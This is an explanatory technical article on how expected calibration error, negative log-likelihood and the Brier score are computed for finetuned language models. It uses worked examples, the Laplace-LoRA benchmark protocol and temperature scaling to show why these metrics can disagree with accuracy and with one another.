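# Calibration metrics for finetuned language models: expected calibration error, negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and their disagreements with accuracy

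## How a finetuned model's answer becomes a probability

Calibration metrics measure how closely a model's probabilities for its answers match how often those answers are right. A language model first learns from a huge body of general text (pretraining). Finetuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task, sometimes only a few hundred questions with known answers. This usually raises accuracy on the task but often makes the probabilities worse. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, describe finetuned models as often overconfident, especially after training on small datasets, and name medical diagnosis and finance among the fields where this is a particular problem.

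Researchers usually report up to four numbers about a model finetuned on multiple-choice or true/false questions. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the option with the highest probability is the right one. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score depends on the probabilities of all the options. One version of a model can have higher accuracy than another but worse NLL, and a change that improves ECE can leave accuracy unchanged. All four numbers are calculated from the same list of probabilities, one for each option.

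### From logits to confidence

A school science question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together to warm them quickly: (A) dry palms, (B) wet palms, (C) palms covered with oil or (D) palms covered with lotion. A language model processes the question as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Logits can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not yet probabilities.

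Suppose the logits for the letters A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit z and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials here are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and they add up to 11.48. Division gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. An option whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always e times (about 2.7 times) as probable. Doubling every logit doubles the differences, and the probabilities become 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002. The chosen answer is still A, so accuracy stays the same, but the other three metrics can all change.

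The model's confidence on this question is the highest probability it gives any answer, 0.64. This question alone can't show whether that confidence is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many questions together. If a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.64 and gets about 64 right, it is calibrated at that level. If it gets only 45 right, it is overconfident there, and if it gets 80 right, it is underconfident.

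### Why only the answer tokens count

The example left out most of the vocabulary. The token after a question could also be "The", a line break or a lower-case letter, and softmax over the full vocabulary gives each of these some probability. If such tokens get 20% in total, A, B, C and D get 0.515, 0.190, 0.070 and 0.026. The 0.515 reflects both doubt about the physics and the chance that the next token isn't an option letter, but only the doubt about the physics matters here.

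Yang and colleagues reduce the problem with a prompt that tells the model to select one of the choices, gives the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural next token. For true/false questions, they instruct the model to answer with only one of those two words. They then keep only the logits of the permitted answers.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, write the same idea as a formula. Let T be the set of permitted answer tokens and p(y | x) the full-vocabulary probability of token y after prompt x. The renormalised probability is

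p_T(y | x) = p(y | x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(t | x) over all t in T,

and it is zero for every token outside T. With Z = 0.80 the division restores 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. This has to come out the same as a softmax over the four logits alone, because the full-vocabulary sum sits in both numerator and denominator and cancels.

Renormalising hides Z, so a model with only 1% of its probability on the four letters could still show a confidence of 0.64. It also sets a minimum confidence, because the highest of four probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.25, and the higher of two is at least 0.5. A confidence of 0.55 therefore means something quite different on a true/false question than on George's four-option question.

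### What finetuning changes

Retraining all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and the experiments in this field mostly train a LoRA adapter instead. The method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who guessed that the change a new task requires in a weight matrix has a simple structure. They freeze the pretrained matrix W₀ and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A (no relation to the answer letters). For an input x, the output of the layer becomes

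h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α is fixed. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 entries, 1/256 of the 16.8 million in W₀. Yang and colleagues put the total number of adapter entries at roughly 6 million for Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter adds nothing at first and the model's behavior is unchanged. After training, the product can be added into W₀ so that the model runs as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the same product, zero start and merging.

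Training adjusts the adapter to reduce a loss. For each training question, the loss is the NLL of the correct answer token, which is minus the natural logarithm of that token's probability. The correct answer to George's question is dry palms, which has a probability of about 0.64, so the loss is 0.44. If the correct answer were lotion, the loss would be 3.44.

The loss changes with each option's logit at a rate of p − 1 for the correct option and p for a wrong one, where p is the probability the model gives that option. In the example, the four rates are −0.36, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A training step therefore tends to raise the logit of A and lower the others, even though the model already answers this question correctly. The rates shrink as the probability of A approaches one, but they never reach zero. Finetuning can thus keep raising the model's confidence on its training questions long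 after it answers all of them correctly, and the loss doesn't measure whether the same confidence is justified on new questions.

Papers differ slightly in which probability goes into the loss. Yang and colleagues select the answer logits and maximise the likelihood of the correct token among them. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph train on the full-vocabulary probability and renormalise for evaluation. Since −ln p = −ln p_T − ln Z, the training loss in the second method has an extra term, −ln Z, which shrinks as probability moves from other tokens to the permitted answers. In the example with Z = 0.80, it adds 0.22 to the renormalised loss of 0.44. The term approaches zero as Z approaches 1.

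Ordinary finetuning produces one setting of the adapter weights, although many other settings would probably fit a few hundred questions about as well. A Bayesian method instead produces a posterior, a probability distribution over adapter weights given the finetuning data, which researchers can only approximate. Predictions can then come from the posterior-mean model, whose weights are the mean of the posterior, or from a sample ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models (often ten) with weights drawn at random from it.

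### Six datasets and one protocol

Most of the evidence on these metrics for finetuned adapters comes from one experimental set-up. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trace it to the 2023 Laplace-LoRA paper by Yang and colleagues, and write that essentially all later work on Bayesian adapters has used it. The original version finetunes Llama 2 7B on six question datasets. In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the same model and datasets and applied adapters to the same layers.

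| Dataset | Kind of question | Options | Training questions | Evaluation questions | Passes through the training set in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | Fill a blank in a sentence | 2 | 640 | 1,267 | 31 |
| WinoGrande-M | Fill a blank in a sentence | 2 | 2,558 | 1,267 | 8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science, harder | 4 | 1,119 | 299 | 18 |
| ARC-Easy | Science, easier | 4 | 2,251 | 570 | 9 |
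| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 4 | 4,957 | 500 | 4 |
| BoolQ | True or false, given a passage | 2 | 9,427 | 3,270 | 2 |

WinoGrande tests common sense. In one sentence, Ian offers to eat Dennis's menudo, a tripe soup, because one of the two men despises eating intestine, and the model has to pick which man. Crowd workers wrote the sentences, and according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), the creators then used simple classifiers to remove those that were too easy to solve from statistical cues. The S and M versions share their evaluation questions and differ only in the amount of training data, with the smaller set contained in the larger. *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that more training data greatly improved the accuracy of RoBERTa, an earlier language model, from 51.5% with 160 questions, barely better than chance,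 to 79.3% with about 40,000.

The question about George's hands comes from ARC-Challenge. A typical ARC-Easy question is what the green algae in a lichen supply to the fungi (food). OpenBookQA often has the model complete a sentence, such as one about what the sun is responsible for (the right ending is about plants sprouting and wilting). BoolQ pairs a question that someone typed into Google, such as whether Windows Movie Maker is part of Windows Essentials, with a Wikipedia passage. Yang and colleagues shortened the passages to save computation, so the prompt may sometimes lack the sentence that answers the question.

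The three Llama and Qwen studies that follow this protocol all report results after 5,000 training steps of four questions each, whatever the dataset. That makes 20,000 presentations, so a model sees each WinoGrande-S question about 31 times and each BoolQ question about twice (last column of the table). Because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the training answers, overconfidence should be worst where questions are repeated most. The BoolQ results are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues find little overconfidence there after ordinary finetuning and attribute this to the size of the dataset. However, the datasets also differ in difficulty and number of options, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of repetition.

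The evaluation column gives the sizes of the public validation splits, which Yang and colleagues use. *WinoWhat* (2025) explains that the labels of WinoGrande's official test set are not public, so there is little choice for that dataset. Its 1,267 validation questions have balanced answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. ARC does have usable test splits, which Samplawski and colleagues list at 1,172 questions for Challenge and 2,376 for Easy. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph evaluated on these larger splits, so "ARC-Challenge" results in two papers can come from different questions.

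The number of answer options can also differ between papers. A few ARC questions have three or five choices. Yang and colleagues removed them, which leaves 295 of the 299 Challenge questions and 567 of the 570 Easy ones. The dataset summary in *BLoB* lists five labels for both ARC sets, although its prompt template has only four choices. If a fifth letter enters the softmax, it takes some probability from the other four. The effect is probably tiny after finetuning, but it is one more reason to compare methods within a paper before comparing numbers between papers.

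A larger problem is that finetuning newer models adds little accuracy on most of the datasets. Samplawski and colleagues reran the protocol with Qwen3 models and found that finetuning raised accuracy on WinoGrande-S from 51.1% to 76.0%, but on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They saw similarly small gains on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, and left BoolQ out of their reported results, partly because its long passages take a lot of compute. Finetuning on these four of the six datasets teaches such a strong model few new answers, so comparisons on them are mostly of the probabilities attached to answers the model could already give.

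## What ECE, NLL and the Brier score measure

Accuracy depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. On George's question, a model that gives dry palms 0.26 and every other option slightly less gets the same credit as a model that gives dry palms 0.99. ECE, NLL and the Brier score also depend on how large the probabilities are.

### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

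P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p from 0 to 1. ECE is the average absolute difference between the two sides. Hardly any two questions get exactly the same confidence, so nobody can measure the left-hand side directly from a test set. Researchers instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, sort the questions into them by confidence, and compute

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

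Here N is the number of questions in the test set, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that the model answers correctly, and confₘ is its average confidence on them. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) follows *BLoB* in using 15 bins, each about 0.067 wide. The choice of bins affects ECE.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.97 and it gets 51 right (85%). On the other 40 its confidence is 0.57 and it gets 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.12 and 0.08, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.104.

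This model is overconfident on the 60 questions and underconfident on the 40, but ECE uses absolute values, so both gaps raise it. An ECE of 0.104 therefore doesn't show whether the model's confidence should go down or up. Average confidence and accuracy (0.81 and 0.77 here) show that the model is overconfident overall, but they hide its underconfidence on the harder questions.

ECE also doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the options below the top one. On George's question, only the 0.64 for dry palms enters the calculation. ECE would be the same whether the remaining 0.36 were all on wet palms or spread evenly across the three wrong options.

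### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

NLL averages minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option yₙ of each question n:

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(yₙ)

A model gets a low NLL by giving high probability to correct options and, above all, by never giving them a very low one. When NLL is averaged over questions, the exponential of −NLL is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct options, so an NLL of 0.693 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Guo and colleagues write NLL as a sum over questions, but the adapter studies divide by the number of questions, N, so that the value doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

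The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, compares the full list of probabilities with a list that has 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others:

Brier = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ (pₙₖ − tₙₖ)²

where pₙₖ is the probability of option k on question n and tₙₖ is the 1 or 0. For George's question the four squared differences are 0.127, 0.056, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.19. If the correct answer were lotion, the score would be 1.42. Lower is better for the Brier score, as it is for NLL and ECE.

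On questions with more than two options, the Brier score depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, while NLL depends only on the probability of the correct one. Suppose two models both give the correct option 0.6 on a four-option question. The first puts the remaining 0.4 on a single wrong option, and the second divides it equally among all three. NLL is 0.51 for both, but the Brier score is 0.32 for the first and 0.21 for the second. This can't happen on a two-option question, because there is only one wrong option.

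A larger difference is in how they treat confident mistakes. The scores for one two-option question are:

| Probability of the correct option | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.96 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 2.00 |

The Brier penalty is already close to its maximum of 2 when the correct option has a probability of 0.01. NLL has no maximum and rises by 2.30 each time the probability falls by a factor of ten. In a test set of 100 questions, one answer from the last row adds 0.09 to the average NLL but only 0.02 to the Brier score. If the model gave even one correct option a probability of exactly zero, the NLL of the whole test set would be infinite.

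Which treatment is better depends on how the probabilities are used. If someone bets on them or multiplies them with other probabilities, the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters. If a program only checks whether confidence exceeds 0.9 before it acts, that difference hardly matters, and a few extreme answers can make NLL misleading.

### Three versions of the Brier score

The summed version above runs from 0 to 2. Samplawski and colleagues use it in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, as does the rest of this section. For two-option questions, many authors instead square the error of just one option's probability, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) do in the binary examples of *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. The two options' errors are always the same size, so the one-probability score is half the summed score and runs from 0 to 1.

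*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) uses another version of the Brier score, which compares the model's confidence with 1 if the top answer is right and with 0 if it is wrong. This equals the one-probability score on two-option questions, but no fixed factor converts it to the summed score on four-option questions. George's question gets 0.13 by this version and 0.19 by the summed one.

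The formula is the easiest way to tell which version of the Brier score a paper uses. If it has a second sum over the options, or the squared length of a difference between two vectors, the score ranges from 0 to 2. When a paper gives no formula, its reported values may be enough to identify the version. Any value above 1 must come from the summed version. The summed score for a test set is also at least half the error rate. This is because when an answer is wrong, the correct option has some probability p and a rival has at least as much, so the summed score for that question is at least (1 − p)² + p², which is never below 0.5. A paper that reports 70% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.12 therefore can't be summing over options, because the summed score would be at least 0.15. Many results are consistent with both versions, and then a reader has to look at the code.

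### What guessing scores

A model that spreads its probability evenly over K options has an NLL of ln K and a Brier score of 1 − 1/K, whatever the correct answers are. These values are 0.693 and 0.5 (0.25 in the one-probability version) for two options, and 1.386 and 0.75 for four. If an evaluation includes a fifth letter, as the dataset summary in *BLoB* suggests for ARC, they become 1.609 and 0.8. This model's ECE is close to zero if the correct answers are evenly spread over the letters, since its confidence and accuracy are then both about 1/K.

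A model can do worse than these values even if it answers many questions correctly. Samplawski and colleagues finetuned the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, on ARC-Challenge in the ordinary way. It reached 60.1% accuracy, far above the 25% from guessing. Its Brier score was 0.749, almost exactly the value for guessing, and its NLL was 3.964, nearly three times the value for guessing. Judged by NLL, giving every option a probability of 0.25 would be better than using this model's probabilities unadjusted.

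### Why NLL and the Brier score favor the true probabilities

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, so a forecaster has nothing to gain from exaggerating or hedging.

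The answer to George's question is dry palms every time, so "true probability" here describes a group of questions. The group contains all the questions to which a model gives the same probabilities, and the true probability of option A is the share q of those questions on which A is correct. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that calibration is relative to the information that a predictor retains. A better model can split the same questions into groups with different values of q.

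For a two-option question, let p be the probability the model reports for A. The correct option is A with probability q, so the expected NLL is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its derivative with respect to p simplifies to

L′(p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The expected NLL therefore falls as p rises towards q and increases once p has passed it, which makes p = q the only minimum. (If q is 1, the expected NLL is just −ln p, which is lowest at p = 1, and the case q = 0 is the mirror image.)

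For the Brier score, the expected value is 2(1 − p)² with probability q plus 2p² with probability 1 − q. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p² = 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

Only the term 2(p − q)² depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Both scores are therefore strictly proper on two-option questions. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) lists both as strictly proper for any number of options.

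If the true probability q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.611 and an expected Brier score of 0.42. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from q, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.50. Their expected NLLs are 0.693 and 0.765 respectively, so the overconfident report does worse on NLL. Expected accuracy is 70% for any report above 0.5. Accuracy is therefore a proper score, because no report has higher expected accuracy than reporting q, but it isn't strictly proper, because reports of 0.51 and 0.99 do just as well.

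These results apply to expected scores on new questions. They don't guarantee that finetuning on NLL produces true probabilities, because a model can keep lowering its loss on repeated training questions by becoming more confident.

### Why a model can have zero ECE without being useful

In an example adapted from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, a true/false test has equal numbers of two kinds of question. The answer is "true" for 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. A model that can't tell the kinds apart might always give "true" a probability of 0.5, the base rate (the overall share of questions whose answer is "true"). It is right half the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. A model that recognises the two kinds and gives "true" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is right 90% of the time and also has an ECE of zero.

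Both proper scores are better for the informed model. Its NLL is 0.325, compared with 0.693 for the base-rate model, and its Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0.50. Always predicting the base rate gives perfect calibration whatever that rate is. *JUCAL* (2026) mentions this as a reason to be cautious about ECE, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that in weather forecasting the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast, though not a very informative one.

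On a limited number of questions, the base-rate model can have a lower ECE than a model that reports the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3. If a forecaster reports them exactly and no two are the same, an ECE without bins compares each report with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an expected ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

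Bins reduce this problem by pooling similar reports, but they don't remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the average report never increases ECE, with or without bins, whatever the outcomes. For example, the model with 100 questions has an ECE of 0.104 because it has one gap in each direction. If it reported its average confidence of 0.81 on every question, the gaps would partly cancel and ECE would fall to 0.04.

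They also construct a calibration measure whose expected value is lowest only for the true probabilities. It uses two bins with a boundary at a random point and squares the total error in each. But on a large test set, no calibration measure can show that the base-rate model is uninformative, because that model is calibrated. Checking whether a model is informative as well as calibrated requires an additional measure.

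In the true/false example, a user could spot the base-rate model by its low accuracy. That check wouldn't work for a transformation described in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), which sets the confidence of every answer to the model's overall accuracy. The model with 100 questions would keep all its answers and give each one a confidence of 0.77. Its accuracy would still be 77% and its ECE would be zero, but a user could no longer tell the questions it gets right 85% of the time from those it gets right 65% of the time.

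*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. For example, the finetuned Qwen3 model with 91.8% accuracy on ARC-Challenge would have an ECE of only 0.07 if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.99. Given enough test questions, a high ECE is still a reliable sign that something is wrong with the probabilities, but models of almost any quality, from useless to very good, can have a low ECE.

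### The calibration part and the refinement part

NLL and the Brier score measure calibration and information together, but the two can be separated. Berta and colleagues trace the two-part split of the Brier score to Sanders in 1963 and a related three-part split to Murphy in 1973. Bröcker extended the three-part split to every strictly proper score, for forecasts with any finite number of options. He mentions that DeGroot and Fienberg had covered two-option forecasts in 1982, but that not many atmospheric scientists noticed.

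The derivation starts by putting all questions with the same list of probabilities p into one group. Let c be the list of shares with which each option is actually correct in that group. The average score in the group is then the sum of two terms that are never negative. One measures the distance from p to c and the other depends on c alone. For two options and the Brier score, this is the equation from the proof above with c in place of q. For any number of options, the terms are:

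| Score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | Σₖ cₖ ln(cₖ / pₖ) | −Σₖ cₖ ln cₖ |
| Brier | Σₖ (pₖ − cₖ)² | Σₖ cₖ(1 − cₖ) |

The calibration part of NLL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its refinement part is the entropy of c, a measure of uncertainty. The calibration part of the Brier score is a squared distance. Averaging each part over all the groups, weighted by their size, gives its value for the whole test set.

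Berta and colleagues offer a more practical reading. Imagine the best possible rule for relabelling a model's probabilities, one that replaces every p with the corresponding c. The calibration part is the amount by which this rule lowers the score, and the refinement part is what remains. For the model with 100 questions, assuming that its accuracy doesn't depend on which letter it chooses, the parts are:

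| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | NLL: calibration | NLL: refinement | Brier: calibration | Brier: refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.97 | 85% | 0.129 | 0.423 | 0.029 | 0.255 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 65% | 0.013 | 0.647 | 0.013 | 0.455 |
| All 100 | 0.81 | 77% | 0.083 | 0.513 | 0.022 | 0.335 |

The total NLL is 0.595 and the total Brier score is 0.357. Calibration makes up 14% of the NLL but only 6% of the Brier score, mostly because of the 60 confident answers. Their gap between confidence and accuracy is 1.5 times that of the other 40. Per answer, this makes their calibration part a little over twice as large in the Brier score but nearly ten times as large in NLL, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows steeply when a model gives almost no probability to something that happens fairly often.

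Relabelling confidences of 0.97 as 0.85 and 0.57 as 0.65 would bring ECE to zero and leave an NLL of 0.513. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.77 would also bring ECE to zero, but the NLL would be 0.539 because the two groups would no longer be distinguished. Neither change would affect accuracy. In other cases, ideal relabelling can change the answers. For example, if a model is right on only 40% of the two-option questions it answers at a given confidence level, ideal relabelling would switch those answers to the other option.

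The three-part split writes refinement as the score of the base-rate forecast minus a term called resolution. For evenly balanced two-option questions, the base-rate forecast scores the same as guessing. Resolution is the average distance between the share in each group and the base rate. In the example it is 0.693 − 0.513 = 0.181 for NLL (computed before rounding) and 0.5 − 0.335 = 0.165 for the Brier score. A model with high resolution sorts questions into groups where one answer is almost always correct, while a model that always forecasts the base rate has zero resolution.

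No relabelling rule can create this kind of information. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the refinement part into the information a model loses when it turns a question into probabilities and the uncertainty that would remain for someone who used everything in the question. In their example with 90% and 10% chances, the base-rate model's Brier score of 0.50 has no calibration part, only 0.32 of lost information and 0.18 of remaining uncertainty. Only a different model could recover the 0.32. School science questions have agreed answers, so their remaining uncertainty should be close to zero, apart from faulty questions. Nearly all of the refinement part would then be knowledge that the model lacks or fails to use.

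ECE is related to the calibration part of the Brier score and NLL. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) treats it as a variant of the same expected distance between the original and recalibrated probabilities, with an absolute difference instead of a squared distance or a divergence. But because ECE uses only the top option's confidence, it combines groups of predictions that the full decomposition keeps separate. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.8, and is right 90% of the time when it answers "true" and 70% of the time when it answers "false". If both answers are equally common, its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, but the calibration part is 0.02 for the Brier score and about 0.03 for NLL. With four options, ECE can also miss errors in the probabilities below the top one.

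Nobody knows the shares c for a real model, so researchers have to estimate the two parts. Berta and colleagues find that the parts reach their minima at different points in training. They suggest estimating them with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number chosen on separate validation data. The score after scaling estimates the refinement part, and the reduction in the score estimates the calibration part. One number can't correct every kind of calibration error, so this method probably underestimates the calibration part somewhat.

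Samplawski and colleagues report that temperature scaling left the small Qwen3 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge at 60.1% but lowered its NLL from 3.964 to 1.060 and its Brier score from 0.749 to 0.544. If these reductions are used to estimate the effect of miscalibration, it accounts for about 73% of the NLL but only 27% of the Brier score. If another method greatly lowers this model's NLL, it has most likely made the probabilities less extreme. A similar proportional improvement in the Brier score would be harder to explain unless the model had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

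## Worked cases in which the metrics disagree

The four metrics disagree about two hypothetical models that answer the same 100 two-option questions. Model A answers every question with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. Model B answers every question with 99% confidence and gets 80 right. Each model's accuracy is the same whichever option it chooses.

All of a model's answers fall into one bin, so ECE is a single gap: |0.70 − 0.70| = 0 for A and |0.80 − 0.99| = 0.19 for B. For the other two scores, the correct option has the model's full confidence when the answer is right and the remainder when it is wrong:

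NLL of A = 0.7 × (−ln 0.70) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.30) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611

NLL of B = 0.8 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.01) = 0.008 + 0.921 = 0.929

Brier score of A = 0.7 × 2 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 2 × 0.70² = 0.126 + 0.294 = 0.420

Brier score of B = 0.8 × 2 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 2 × 0.99² = 0.000 + 0.392 = 0.392

B is better on accuracy and the Brier score, and A is better on ECE and NLL.

### Why the two proper scores disagree

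The split between NLL and the Brier score may look odd, because on one two-option question they can't disagree. Both improve whenever the correct option gets more probability, and Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that they then rank any set of answers identically. The disagreement comes from adding up right and wrong answers:

| Total over 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
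|---|---|---|
| NLL, right answers | 70 × 0.357 = 25.0 | 80 × 0.010 = 0.8 |
| NLL, wrong answers | 30 × 1.204 = 36.1 | 20 × 4.605 = 92.1 |
| Brier, right answers | 70 × 0.18 = 12.6 | 80 × 0.0002 = 0.0 |
| Brier, wrong answers | 30 × 0.98 = 29.4 | 20 × 1.96 = 39.2 |

B has ten fewer wrong answers than A, but its wrong answers add more to the total under both scores. In the Brier score, B's wrong answers add 9.8 more than A's and its right answers add 12.6 less, so B has the better total. In NLL, B's wrong answers add 56.0 more and its right answers only 24.2 less, so A has the better total.

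With 80 right answers, B would have a better NLL than A at any confidence between about 0.58 and 0.94. If its confidence stayed at 0.99, it would need 87 right answers to beat A on NLL. With 80 right answers, B would have a better Brier score than A even at 100% confidence (0.40 against 0.42), although its NLL would then be infinite.

NLL and the Brier score can rank two models differently on a single four-option question. Suppose one model gives the correct option 0.60 and one wrong option 0.40, while another gives the correct option 0.57 and divides the rest evenly among the other three. The first has the better NLL (0.51 against 0.56), but the second has the better Brier score (0.25 against 0.32). Bickel remarks that students would probably find it unfair to score lower despite giving the correct answer a higher probability.

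He concludes that such differences in ranking can be significant, although the two rules ranked students very similarly in one set of exam data. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students gave probabilities for the four options of each question on a 15-question exam. The rank correlation between total marks under the two rules was 0.991, but it fell as low as 0.906 for single questions. These students were marked by the logarithmic rule, so they had a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero. Finetuning puts no comparable pressure on a model that already answers its training questions correctly, so its scores on new questions could differ far more under the two rules.

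### B after temperature scaling

The calibration and refinement parts show where B loses. A is calibrated, so its scores are all refinement. B's scores split as follows:

| Score of B | Refinement part | Calibration part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.429 | 0.929 |
| Brier | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.320 | 2 × 0.19² = 0.072 | 0.392 |

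B has the better refinement term under both scores. Its calibration term makes up 46% of its NLL but only 18% of its Brier score, so B ranks behind A only on NLL.

Temperature scaling can remove this part. On a two-option question, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595 between the logits. A confidence of 0.80 needs a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. The temperature is therefore 4.595/1.386, or about 3.3. As *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out, dividing logits by a positive number never changes which is largest, so B keeps all its answers. Its scores are now:

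| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| B, unscaled | 80% | 0.19 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
| B, temperature 3.3 | 80% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |

B ties with A on ECE and does better on every other metric. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found a reversal of this kind with image classifiers. When they averaged the predictions of several networks, adding predictions on altered copies of each image made the likelihood worse before temperature scaling and better after it. They conclude that NLL comparisons are fair only when each model has its own best temperature.

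That is the right comparison if the user will fit a temperature before using the model. Fitting one requires labelled questions that the model hasn't trained on, which are scarce when a dataset has only 640 training questions. Yang and colleagues say an advantage of their Bayesian method is that it needs no separate validation set. Without such questions, the user has to use B unscaled, so the relevant NLL is 0.929.

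The example also chooses the temperature using the same 100 answers that it scores, which biases the scores slightly. Ashukha and colleagues avoid this by splitting a test set in half, fitting the temperature on one half and scoring the other, then swapping the halves. They average over five random splits. A small sample still leaves the temperature uncertain. With 89 items, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* estimated a multiplier of 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.41.

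### What other temperatures do

B's accuracy is 80% at every temperature in this table:

| Temperature | Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.999999 | 0.200 | 2.757 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.190 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.109 | 0.555 | 0.344 |
| 3.3 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.085 | 0.519 | 0.335 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.187 | 0.581 | 0.390 |

All three scores are best at a temperature of 3.3, but they rise differently on either side. B's ECE is almost the same at temperatures of 1 and 10, and so is its Brier score, but its NLL falls from 0.929 to 0.581. A large drop in NLL can thus come from replacing severe overconfidence with equally severe underconfidence.

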